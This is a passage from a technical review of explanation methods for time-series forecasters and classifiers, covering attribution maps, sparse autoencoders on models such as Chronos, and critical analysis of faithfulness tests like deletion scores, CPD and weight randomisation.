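The forecast step enters this formula only through $s_h$. Differences between forecast steps therefore reflect a built-in assumption that distant forecasts use a longer history, and the method does not measure whether the network does this. The formula is a running total, so it can never fall as $j$ grows. If $j$ counts backwards from the present, the oldest step would always score highest, but the scores in the published map for weather data are concentrated on recent steps. Either the numbering runs the other way or the code differs from the formula.

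Li and colleagues tested the method on MOMENT, a pretrained model, with 128 past steps and 72 forecast steps. A forecast step passes if replacing its top-scored past steps with the dataset average moves the forecast enough, and by clearly more than replacing random or low-scored steps does. These are the percentages that passed:

| Dataset | Random scores | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP | NVExplain |
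|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 13.9 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

On the transformer data, NVExplain took 2 seconds, compared with 20 for TimeSHAP and 52 for Integrated Gradients. The comparison doesn't include a method that simply picks the latest steps. Forecasters often depend most on recent values, so a map that always gives older steps less weight might pass this test without using any information about the network.

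### A forecaster that reads a fifth of its input

IB-Forecast builds the explanation into the network. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, designed it to forecast from a small selection of the input, in four steps:

1. Subtract each channel's average and divide by its standard deviation, then subtract a learned daily or weekly profile. What remains is the window's deviation from its usual pattern.
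2. Cut the deviations into patches, and let a small transformer open or close a gate for each patch in each channel. A penalty keeps the share of open gates near a budget that the user sets.
3. Forecast the future deviations from the open patches alone.
4. Add the profile back and restore the scale and the average.

The network processes a closed patch as if the channel had followed its usual rhythm there, so this filler is more natural than a flat line of zeros.

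IB-Forecast selected patches with almost no loss of accuracy. Its mean squared error over five datasets was 0.344, compared with 0.343 for the best black-box forecaster in the comparison. On three of the datasets, Zheng and colleagues scored the selection as the change in the forecast when they deleted the selected patches minus the change when they kept only those patches, so higher is better. IB-Forecast's masks selected 14 to 20 percent of the patches and scored 0.95, 0.92 and 0.85. Occlusion, applied to the same network with the same number of patches, scored 0.82, 0.64 and 0.70.

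The explanation is faithful only for a fixed level and scale, which the test holds constant. The average and standard deviation in step 1 come from the whole window, including the closed patches, so changes in those patches can still affect the forecast. For example, if 12 readings in a closed stretch of a 96-reading window each rise by 8 units, the channel's average rises by 1, and step 4 adds that average to every forecast value.

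The score also tends to be higher when attributions are concentrated in a small part of the input window. A linear forecaster with mathematically exact attributions scored only 0.39 on one dataset because the influence of its inputs was spread over the whole window. Removing the budget penalty opened every gate and gave a meaningless score of 1.0. Because IB-Forecast uses one mask for all forecast steps, it can't show when forecasts for the next hour and the next day depend on different readings.

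### Thirty sales series

A shop manager who acts on a forecast may ask whether a high number comes from a trend or a promotion. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, trained one convolutional network on 174,685 grocery series and explained its 16-day forecasts. The method starts from a neutral input and reveals named groups of inputs, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and the promotions, in a fixed order. Each group's contribution is the change in the forecast when it is revealed, so the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the actual forecast and the forecast for the neutral input.

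However, the credit each component gets depends on the order in which they are revealed. Suppose the forecast is 20 units with nothing revealed, 30 with only the trend, 24 with only the promotion and 44 with both. If the trend comes first, it gets 10 units and the promotion gets 14. If the promotion comes first, it gets 4 and the trend gets 20. Shapley values would average the two orders, giving 15 to the trend and 9 to the promotion. Kechyn acknowledges this dependence but keeps a single order.

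To test faithfulness, Kechyn drew 30 series at random and masked input positions from most to least important. This changed the forecast faster than random masking did, and revealing the positions in the same order recovered it faster. Both effects were statistically significant, but they varied so much between series that some individual explanations are probably no better than chance. The test ranked single positions with a gradient-based Shapley estimator, which is a different method from the one behind the group contributions that a manager would read. It therefore supports the rankings but does not test those contributions.

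In a separate sample of 40 series with both promotion and ordinary days, the median series had almost equal scores on the two kinds of day (a ratio of 1.02), while about a fifth had a ratio above 2. The mean ratio was 2.70, which on its own would have suggested that promotions matter in every series.

### Which series acts on which

The full table also shows which channels the network uses to forecast which others. For example, if past loads score highly for future oil temperatures, an analyst could draw an arrow from load to oil temperature. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that existing scores cannot recover these arrows, and proposes a table indexed by source channel, target channel, past step and forecast step. For the transformer example, this table has the same 4 × 4 × 96 × 24 = 36,864 entries as the full table,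 so the disagreement is about how to compute them.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be successive readings with mean zero and $x_2 = 0.5x_1 + \text{noise}$. Model A returns $x_2$, and model B returns $x_2 - x_1$, so only B uses $x_1$ directly. The marginal influence of $x_1$ is the change in a model's expected output when we learn only $x_1$. It is $0.5x_1$ for A and $0.5x_1 - x_1 = -0.5x_1$ for B. These influences have the same size, so no threshold on size can separate a model that uses $x_1$ from one that doesn't.

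The proof is correct for scores that condition on one input at a time, but most methods in use don't work that way. Standard KernelSHAP fills in the absent values without regard to $x_1$, so changing $x_1$ leaves $x_2$ alone, and in model A the score of $x_1$ is zero. The paper's own experiment with a pair of models like these bears this out:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ when the model ignores it | Score of $x_1$ when the model uses it |
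|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 |

ShapTime, which applies Shapley values to forecasters, fails as predicted. However, KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and Integrated Gradients distinguish the two models, so the paper's general claim does not hold for the most common methods in this case. These methods do fail the paper's other case, in which two readings are exactly proportional. FIT and WinIT, which replace a removed value with a draw from a learned generator, come closest to meeting the paper's requirements but miss the real influence entirely.

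Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, give evidence that such scores can do much better. They prove that one series acts on another at a given delay exactly when the predicted distribution of the second has a nonzero average squared gradient with respect to the first. The proof assumes that

- no hidden factor creates false links between the series,
- no series acts on another within the same time step,
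- the input window is long enough to contain every cause, and
- effects do not cancel exactly.

In simulations, Wang and colleagues trained transformers to forecast and averaged the size of their gradient-based relevance scores over many windows. The causal arrows inferred from these averages matched the true ones as well as or better than those from specialised causal discovery algorithms, especially with many variables or long delays. In deep transformers, attention weights revealed little about the arrows. Accuracy fell as the researchers added hidden variables, which produced false arrows, and real systems nearly always have hidden variables. In Choi, Park and Cho's test on electricity data, three networks ranked the channels in almost unrelated orders. If gradients recovered the true arrows in practice, good forecasters trained on the same data would agree.

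Turning scores into arrows in a causal graph requires a cut-off, which can produce arrows where no causal link exists. *Transforming Causality* (2025) describes a method that divides each output's gradients by their maximum and keeps those above a threshold between 0 and 1. The largest gradient always becomes 1, so every series, even pure noise, gets at least one cause.

Accurate forecasts don't show that the arrows are correct either. *Forecasting Is Not Attribution* (2026) points out that two networks with the same forecasting error can respond differently to perturbed inputs, because training fits them only to the series that occurred. One alternative is to fit a simpler model of the forecaster's behaviour. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) sorts values into bins and estimates how likely the forecaster is to move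 from one combination of bins to the next. For forecasts several steps ahead, each explanation follows a path with one chosen variable per step. With 4 channels and 24 steps there are $4^{24}$ paths, about 280 trillion, so a user has to know which ones to examine.

### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods above score the input or named parts of it, such as the trend and season that Kechris and colleagues separated for TimesFM. They don't show what the network computes between input and output. Each layer represents the input as a hidden state, a list of numbers that rarely mean anything individually. Researchers suspect that each pattern the network represents corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that there are more patterns than numbers in the hidden state.

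A sparse autoencoder looks for these directions. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and TopK sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close to $x$ as possible. For example, if the columns include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the hidden state (1.2, 1.6) is twice the third direction, so one feature describes it instead of two.

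Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the series that activate it most. They test whether it affects the forecast by setting it to zero, putting the altered reconstruction back into the network and measuring how the forecast changes.

### Chronos and the cost of reconstruction

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained autoencoders at six points in Chronos-T5-Large, a pretrained forecaster with 710 million parameters. Three of the points are in the encoder, which reads the past, and three are in the decoder, which writes the forecast. Each autoencoder has 8,192 features, at most 64 of which are active at once. An automatic procedure compared the features with synthetic series that had known trends, seasons, jumps and noise. It could label only 8,462 of the 49,152 features, or 17.2 percent. The labeled share was 59.8 percent in the last encoder layer and at most 5.5 percent in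 the decoder.

The 392 removals all took place in the encoder. Mishra measured the damage as the rise in the continuous ranked probability score, an error measure for forecasts that give a range of possible values:

| Encoder layer | Features labelled | Features removed, one at a time | Median damage | Largest damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 |
| Middle | 25.8% | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 |
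| Last | 59.8% | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 |
| Last, larger sample of data | 59.8% | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 |

Every removal made the forecast worse, and Mishra concludes that every tested feature matters. The last row gives reason to doubt this, because it would be strange if removing each of 200 different features did nearly the same damage, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

The likely reason is the point of comparison. Mishra subtracts the error of the untouched network, but the altered run differs from it in two ways. It lacks one feature, and it uses the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of everything else. If $E(\cdot)$ is the forecast error with a given hidden state, and $\hat{x}_{-j}$ is the reconstruction without feature $j$, the measured damage is

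$$E(\hat{x}_{-j}) - E(x) = \big[E(\hat{x}) - E(x)\big] + \big[E(\hat{x}_{-j}) - E(\hat{x})\big]$$

The first bracket is the cost of reconstruction, which is the same for every feature. Only the second is the effect of feature $j$.

Mishra's other experiment, which removes features cumulatively, supports this reading. In the last encoder layer, the error was 3.59 at the start and 3.58 after all 200 features were removed. If removing one feature raises the error by 2.37 and removing 200 raises it no further, nearly all of that increase must come from something the removals share, which on this reading is the reconstruction. The untouched network's error would then be about 1.2, and reconstruction alone would roughly triple it. Mishra does not report the error for a reconstruction with no features removed, which would settle the matter.

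The results for the early and middle layers are more reliable. A constant increase in error can't explain why removing one feature in the middle layer raises the error 30 times as much as removing the median feature, or why removing 64 features there raises it from 2.61 to 25.32. A few features in that layer clearly matter a great deal.

It is less certain what these features detect. Mishra infers that Chronos relies more on abrupt changes than on seasonal patterns, because its middle layer has 1,024 features labelled as upward jumps and only 45 labelled as seasonal. But the layer has fewer than 10 features labelled as downward jumps, and a model that relied on abrupt changes would presumably need to detect both kinds. The imbalance between upward and downward jumps may come from the labelling procedure. A more direct test would remove all the jump features together and compare the loss in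 forecast accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of other features.

### Dictionaries with channels and time built in

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, use the comparison that the Chronos study lacks, measuring each removal against the full reconstruction. Their autoencoder also adds three kinds of structure for forecasters that process each channel in patches:

- One dictionary serves all channels, and each channel also has a small private one, so that a pattern common to load and temperature can be a shared feature.
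- One part of the encoder decides whether a feature is present and another estimates its strength, so the pressure to use few features doesn't shrink the strengths.
- A penalty discourages the features from changing between neighbouring patches. Its weight is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between the raw patches. It is 1 for identical patches and 0.14 at a distance of 2, which leaves the features free to change when the signal does.

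Liu and Xie compared TSAE with four standard autoencoders on PatchTST, a transformer forecaster, using four datasets. TSAE's reconstructions preserved the forecast best on every dataset, with 4 to 26 percent less error than the next best method. Its features also switched on and off least often. Its advantage in preserving forecasts may come partly from a final round of training for that goal, which the other autoencoders did not get. On a linear forecaster, a standard autoencoder did better.

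Neither result shows that the features are easier to understand. Other autoencoders often matched simple properties of the signal, such as slope or volatility, better than TSAE did. TSAE also averaged 205 to 251 active features per patch, which is a lot to inspect. In a case study, removing selected shared features moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as far as removing control features that were active about as often. For private features, the ratio was 3.0 on one dataset but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the others.

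*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) ties each feature to particular times and variables. The networks it explains use about 135 variables from 48-hour intensive-care stays to predict death, readmission or a long stay. Each feature in its autoencoder, TI-SAE, has up to four bell-shaped time windows and a short list of variables. For example, a feature might cover falling blood pressure and rising doses of a drug that supports it, between hours 10 and 20. A separate network then selects the features that drive each patient's prediction.

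They removed the highest-scored measurements, replaced them with the patient's nearest other values, and averaged the change in the prediction:

| Network | TI-SAE | Temporal saliency rescaling | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| The same, pretrained | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| HyMaTE | 0.097 | 0.062 | 0.049 |
| BAT | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.031 |
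| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.071 | 0.067 |

TI-SAE performs best on four networks but fails on the fifth, whose hidden states mix the variables so thoroughly that a feature cannot single out a few. Removing the short lists of variables lowered its faithfulness score by 58 to 75 percent. Removing the time windows and the grouping by organ system hardly changed that score but made the features less readable, as the share that stayed within one organ system fell from 91.9 to 36.9 percent.

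Yeo and colleagues also checked whether the dictionary was stable. When they retrained it from scratch, matched features shared 77 percent of their variables. A dictionary trained on one hospital database kept most of its faithfulness on later patients from another (0.130, down from 0.149), while the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients fell by almost half. Four clinicians gave the labels of 30 features average ratings between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. A language model wrote those labels from the typical patients for each feature, so the ratings show that the labels are plausible. Only the removal tests test whether the network uses the features.

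## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers test whether an attribution map matches the model in two main ways. They remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and see how the output changes, or they plant a pattern in synthetic data and measure how well the high scores overlap it. Removal measures what the network responds to, whereas the planted pattern is what the network would be expected to learn. The two tests often disagree, and either can give a poor explanation a high score.

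*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists another test, which checks whether the scores add up to the change in output. Methods that satisfy completeness pass it automatically.

### Removing parts in both orders

The simplest removal test deletes the highest-scoring parts of the input once and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Researchers call this fall comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the fall when only those parts remain.

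A large drop in class probability after deleting parts of a series doesn't show that those parts mattered. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes a classifier whose class probability dropped from 1 to 0 after one or two small replacements, whichever parts were replaced, because the replacement values had pushed the series out of distribution. A test that deletes only the top-ranked parts would have given the attribution map an excellent score.

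The degradation score controls for this by running the deletion twice, once from the most important part downwards and once from the least important part upwards. If $p_i$ is the probability of the class after $i$ deletions, then

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{least first}} - p_i^{\text{most first}}\big)$$

For example, with three deletions:

| Deletions so far | 1 | 2 | 3 |
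|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, least important first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Probability, most important first | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The score is the average difference, 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the filler ruins the series after any deletion, both rows fall to zero together, and so does the score. A negative score means the map ranks the parts backwards.

Comparing the two replacement orders doesn't cancel every effect of the filler. In an ECG, the QRS complex is usually both the highest-scoring and the tallest part of a heartbeat. Replacing it with zeros creates a far bigger jump than replacing a quiet stretch, so the out-of-distribution effect is larger when the most important parts are replaced first, which improves the map's score.

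Šimić and colleagues tested 23 fillers with 12 attribution methods and five network architectures. No filler or attribution method was best in every case, and the choice of filler mattered more than the size of the deleted regions. Image research has a similar problem. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the filler.

Their remedy is to use several fillers and weight each one by how well it separates important from unimportant parts. They combine a variant of the degradation score that gives early deletions more weight with a measure of consistency, which is the share of series with a positive score minus the share with a negative one. In their worked example, with random noise as the filler, occlusion ranks first and Integrated Gradients second. With the series mean, Integrated Gradients ranks first and occlusion third.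 Each filler's weight is the square of its best combined score, which is 0.049 for noise and 0.451 for the mean. The mean therefore counts about 84 times as much as noise, and Integrated Gradients ranks first overall. This method assumes that a filler that produces high scores is a good filler.

Two other designs avoid testing the original network on damaged series by using retrained or separate classifiers instead. *TimeSliver* describes a test that reveals the best-ranked time points step by step and retrains the model on them each time. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* measures the effect of deletions on a committee of separately trained "referee" classifiers, averaged over four fillers. Both designs show whether the highlighted parts contain information about the class, but a map could do well on them even if the network being explained ignored those parts.

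### Planting a pattern and measuring overlap

With synthetic data, the tester knows where the informative time points are and can compute a map's precision and recall. Lowering the threshold score at which a point counts as highlighted raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises precision and recall across all thresholds in one number.

Suppose a series has eight time points, two of them informative, and the map ranks those two first and third. Precision is 1 at the first rank and 2/3 at the third. A common way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve is to average these two values, which gives 0.83.

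A random ranking scores about the share of informative points, here 0.25. Datasets with longer patterns therefore give higher areas for no effort, and the normalised version subtracts this:

$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \text{share}}{1 - \text{share}}$$

In the example it is 0.58/0.75 = 0.78. A perfect map scores 1 and a random one about 0.

This test can give a faithful map a low score, because the network may use only part of the planted pattern, or none of it. Suppose the pattern is a raised level that lasts 60 of 150 steps, and the network recognises it from the jump at each end. A faithful map ranks those two steps first and the rest in no particular order, so its normalised area is only about 0.07.

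The network may also identify the class from parts of the series outside the pattern. Suppose the raised level is 1 unit high in one class and 2 units high in the other, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If each series is then rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, the standard deviation of the noise outside the pattern falls to about 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second. A network could tell the classes apart from those parts alone, and a map that correctly highlighted them would score poorly because they lie outside the pattern.

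High accuracy on the synthetic data does not rule this out. Testers can check by replacing the planted window with background noise and seeing whether the network's accuracy falls to chance.

### When opposite effects cancel

Removal tests have a second problem when a map marks evidence both for and against the prediction. If removing one point raises the output by 0.3 and removing another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves it unchanged, so two points that each matter look irrelevant. Removing the points one at a time and adding up the sizes of the changes gives 0.6.

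Jang and colleagues built a measure on this idea alongside their attribution method TIMING. Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD) removes the $K$ points with the largest absolute scores, one after another, and adds up the changes:

$$\text{CPD}(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\lVert F(x_k) - F(x_{k+1}) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $x_k$ is the series after $k$ removals and $F$ returns the probabilities of all classes. With two classes, a change of 0.3 in one probability changes the other by the same amount, so the formula counts it twice and the example gives 1.2.

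The cancelling matters in practice. On hospital mortality data, Jang and colleagues masked the top 10 percent of points by Integrated Gradients and found that 97.4 percent of predictions stayed the same. When they ranked the points by the signed scores of the same attributions, so that the removed points all pushed the prediction the same way, only 85.5 percent stayed the same. That beat Extrmask, the best of the learned masks in that test, which left 93.0 percent unchanged.

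CPD changed the order of the methods on the same data:

| Method | Accuracy after masking the top 20% (lower is better) | CPD over the top 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ContraLSP | 0.921 | 0.013 |
| Extrmask | 0.932 | 0.204 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| TimeX++ | 0.987 | 0.027 |

ContraLSP fell from the best of 14 methods to the worst. Integrated Gradients, which had looked mediocre, came second to TIMING. TimeX++ scored poorly on both measures, so its 0.027 against 0.342 widens an existing gap.

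The columns also differ in how many points are removed, and 50 points are only about 3 percent of the table. But when Jang and colleagues computed CPD over the top 10 percent, Integrated Gradients still led with 0.549, compared with 0.051 for ContraLSP and 0.074 for TimeX++. The order among the gradient methods is less certain. With zeros as the filler, TIMING scored 0.597 and GradientSHAP, a close relative of Integrated Gradients, scored 0.522. With averages, both scored 0.250.

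CPD can also rank methods differently from how well they recover planted patterns. On one synthetic dataset, ContraLSP located the informative cells with a recall of 0.85, against 0.43 for Integrated Gradients, and with slightly higher precision. Yet its CPD was lower, at 0.158 against 0.196.

CPD can reward erratic outputs because it adds up every change in the output, regardless of the final value. The total is 0.8 for a probability that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1, and 2.4 for one that falls to 0.1, returns to 0.9 and falls to 0.1 again. If the swings arise because half-deleted series are unlike anything in the network's training data, they still improve the map's score. Šimić and colleagues regard such fluctuations as a possible sign of an unsuitable filler or a wrong ranking.

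The order of removal can also inflate the measure. Suppose a network converts a total into a probability with the usual S-shaped curve. The total starts at zero, and removing four points changes it by −2, −2, +2 and +2. In that order, the sizes of the changes in probability add up to 0.96. If negative and positive points alternate, the sum is 1.52, because the output stays on the steep part of the curve. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate the measure, and say that methods should not choose the order by sign.

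Cumulative Prediction Preservation complements CPD by computing the same sum for the lowest-ranked points, which should be small. A large sum can reveal that the replacement values disturb the network wherever they are inserted. The measure also showed that removing points Extrmask and ContraLSP ranked as unimportant changed the mortality predictions considerably, apparently because these methods give no importance to evidence against the prediction. Removing points in random order would be another useful control, since an importance map should be credited only for how much it improves on that order.

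### One class can produce the whole score

Averaging degradation scores over a test set can also hide differences between classes. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) computed these scores on four public datasets, using two networks, five attribution methods and six fillers plus a range of constants. On FordB, a two-class set of engine-noise recordings, deletions barely changed the predictions for one class but strongly changed them for the other.

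A plausible reason is that a network can treat one class as the default. If it outputs "no fault" unless it detects signs of a fault, erasing parts of a fault-free recording won't change the output, even if the map is perfect. More generally, Baer and colleagues suspect that networks associate particular filler values with particular classes.

The adjusted score is the average score minus a penalty equal to half the difference between the two classes' scores. When both classes have the same number of series, it equals the score of the lower-scoring class. For occlusion with zeros as the filler on FordA, a related dataset, the average was 0.205 and the adjusted score was −0.001. One class must therefore have scored about 0.41 and the other about zero. If 90 percent of the test series had come from the class that scored about zero, the same maps would have averaged about 0.04.

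The fillers with the highest average scores, such as zeros, often had the largest differences between classes. This is a problem for the weighting scheme of Šimić and colleagues, which gives a filler more weight the higher its best score. Their consistency measure offers some protection because it falls when a class's scores are scattered around zero, but it doesn't fall when they are tiny and positive.

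In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, the same group (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) generated eight datasets of 150-step series with planted patterns to find out whether the maps or the test were at fault. Each dataset used one of four patterns (a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend), and its two classes differed in either the pattern's height or its length. The group trained ResNet and InceptionTime models and explained them with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion.

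The maps for the class with the taller or longer pattern scored better on overlap with the planted pattern in seven of the eight datasets, but the maps for the other class scored better on removal in six of the eight. Across individual series, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

The results for Integrated Gradients on sine waves of different heights show how far apart the tests can be. The removal test here uses zeros as the filler:

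| Network | Class | Overlap (AUC-PR′) | Removal (DS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Low wave | 0.170 | 0.778 |
| ResNet | High wave | 0.262 | −0.067 |
| InceptionTime | Low wave | 0.256 | 0.537 |
| InceptionTime | High wave | 0.645 | 0.415 |

For ResNet, the maps of low waves located the wave barely better than chance, but deleting the points they ranked highest destroyed the prediction. The maps of high waves located the wave slightly better but failed this removal test.

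Baer and colleagues conclude that the two tests measure different things and that researchers should be careful with removal scores. Their data are consistent with this but do not show which test to distrust. Because they rescaled every series, the background noise differed between classes as described above, and some of the evidence may have been outside the planted window. They tested only single-channel series with one pattern and did not include attribution methods made for time series.

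### GRAIL under two ways of removing evidence

Methods that choose a filler to compute their scores have an advantage in tests that use the same filler. Menadjiev and colleagues measured the size of this advantage for GRAIL, which fills gaps with generated regions. They scored GRAIL and 12 comparison methods twice, once using the same kind of generator to replace regions and once using a conventional replacement that isn't designed to keep the series realistic. They measured faithfulness as the rank correlation between a region's importance in the explanation and the model's response to replacing that region.

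| Data | GRAIL, generated | GRAIL, conventional | Integrated Gradients, generated | Integrated Gradients, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.872 | −0.184 | −0.288 | 0.568 |
| ECG beats | 0.828 | 0.374 | 0.518 | 0.426 |
| LUDB | 0.657 | 0.535 | 0.317 | 0.406 |
| FordA | 0.864 | 0.048 | 0.077 | 0.311 |

On the synthetic data, the ranking of the two methods reverses when the kind of removal changes, and the lower-ranked method has a negative score each time. A paper that reported only one kind of removal could have presented either method as the clear winner, depending on which kind it chose.

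A network can respond strongly when a region is replaced with a flat line and hardly at all when it is replaced with ordinary values, or the reverse, so neither negative score shows that a method is broken. For instance, zeros leave a normal ST segment almost unchanged, while a segment drawn from heart-attack patients may flip the diagnosis. A faithfulness ranking therefore depends on both the explainer and the way of removing evidence, and it is weak evidence about the explainer alone.

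A method's lead is better evidence if it holds under both kinds of removal. GRAIL beat Integrated Gradients under both on LUDB, though on only 20 recordings. It did not beat every method, however. With conventional removal, KernelSHAP beat it on LUDB by 0.611 to 0.535, and eight of the 12 comparison methods beat it on ECG beats. These figures do not support Menadjiev and colleagues' claim that GRAIL still wins on real data with conventional removal, but they do support the weaker claim that the two tests disagree less on real heartbeats.

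### Scrambling the network

Another test replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, without deleting any of the input. If a map reflects what the network has learned, this should change it completely. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, randomising it one layer at a time from the output backwards. The maps from most of the 12 attribution methods lost all resemblance to the originals, but those from plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation (a gradient variant that passes back only positive signals) kept some.

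Then they ran a removal test on 90 ECG networks, ten for each of nine diagnoses. Starting with the top-ranked values, they replaced 1 percent of the input at a time, up to 30 percent, with values interpolated from the neighbours plus a little noise. They tracked the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing. The area fell most steeply with SmoothGrad's ranking, to about 0.50. It fell to about 0.65 with plain gradients, to 0.75 with most other methods, and only to 0.92 with Grad-CAM.

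So SmoothGrad, which did best at removal, produces maps that depend only partly on the trained weights. It may have done well because it emphasises sharp changes in the signal, and interpolating across the sharp parts of a heartbeat would harm any ECG classifier's performance. A removal test cannot distinguish a map that marks sharp changes from one that shows what this particular network uses.

### A workable protocol

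Each test covers for a weakness in another, so a sensible evaluation combines them:

1. Randomise the network's weights and confirm that the map changes. Drop any method that fails.
2. Choose at least three fillers, including a realistic one if a generator is available, and write down what each comparison means. "Less important than a flat line" and "less important than a normal beat" are different findings.
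3. Delete regions of 2 to 5 percent of the series, the size that Šimić and colleagues recommend. Do it from the most important end, from the least important end, in random order, and in order of the signal's own size.
4. Report the degradation score and CPD together. A high CPD with a degradation score near zero suggests either cancelling evidence or an erratic output, and the random order helps to tell which.
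5. Report every score by class and show the spread between series.
6. Plant patterns of the kind expected in the real data, confirm that the network uses them, and measure the overlap.
7. Call one method better than another only where the order holds across fillers. Otherwise, name the filler with the result.

Kechyn's study of sales forecasts is a good example of the fifth step. For each series, it computes the gap between the map's deletion curve and a random one, then tests whether the average gap differs from zero. The standard deviation of the gaps was about as large as their mean. If the gaps were normally distributed, roughly one series in six would have a map worse than random.

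Baer's Python package xaitimesynth (2026) builds each series by adding a planted pattern to a background, and records the pattern's position as a mask. In its introductory example, each series has 100 steps and contains a pulse or a short oscillation, which lasts 30 steps and starts at a random point on a noisy background. Users can combine backgrounds such as random walks and seasonal cycles, and can give each channel its own pattern, whether or not the patterns are aligned in time. The package scores attribution maps by the area under the precision-recall curve and seven other measures, including the share of total attribution that falls inside the mask. Baer warns that a network can learn to separate the classes by accidental differences, such as in their overall statistics, instead of by the planted patterns.

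xaitimesynth doesn't compute attributions or run removal tests. Captum, a general library for PyTorch models, computes attributions and includes some removal-type measures. TSInterpret offers explanation methods for time series but no measures, and Quantus has a large collection of measures designed mainly for images. Time Interpret has attribution methods for time series and measures of both kinds but does not generate data, so together with xaitimesynth it covers most of the protocol. Splitting the scores by class and comparing several fillers still takes a script of the user's own.

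## Whether people can read the explanations

An attribution map can pass every test of whether it reflects the model and still be useless to the person reading it. The usual display, a heatmap over a line chart, leaves most of the interpretation to the reader. If the heatmap marks the QRS complex in lead V1 as the reason for a hypertrophy score, a cardiologist has to recognise the shape and then guess whether the network used its height, its width, the slope on either side or the distance from the previous beat. A network that relied on any one of these could produce the same heatmap.

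### More channels and unfamiliar axes

Every extra channel adds another chart to read. A cardiologist looking at a twelve-lead ECG has to remember one chart while studying the next. If the network responds to a relation between leads, such as a spike that points up in lead I and down in lead II, the heatmap marks both spikes, and the reader has to notice that their opposite directions matter.

Drawing all the leads in one chart can make them hard to read. Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2025) warn in *Time Series Information Visualization* that line charts do not scale to many series, because the lines clutter the chart and hide one another. They also describe displays that show a selected part in detail next to an overview of the rest, which would suit a heatmap where two of twelve leads hold most of the score. They also recommend showing which values were measured and which a program filled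 in. Otherwise, a heatmap of a hospital record could put its highest score on a blood test that nobody took at that hour, and the doctor would not know.

Readers of a spectrum also have to translate frequencies back into shapes. Making a bell-shaped QRS complex 50% wider narrows its spectrum by a third, so a wide complex has weaker high frequencies. A map that marks the band from 15 to 25 hertz may therefore reflect the width of the complex, which cardiologists measure in milliseconds.

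### Two hundred people and a hidden rule

Forward simulation tests understanding by asking people to predict the model's output from its explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure how accurate a heatmap must be before people can learn from it. Many earlier experiments used photographs, where a participant can recognise a bird without a heatmap, so Baer and colleagues wanted a task in which neither eyesight nor prior knowledge would help.

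The researchers generated series of 200 time steps by combining a random walk, which moves up or down by a small random amount at every step, with a 30-step bump that started at a random position. The bump was 1 unit high and pointed up in class A and down in class B. With a step size of 0.15, a random walk typically drifts by about $0.15\sqrt{30} \approx 0.8$ units in 30 steps, so the background had peaks and valleys about as large as the bump. The researchers assigned the classes themselves instead of training a network, so they knew the correct explanation exactly. They presented the classes as the decisions of an AI.

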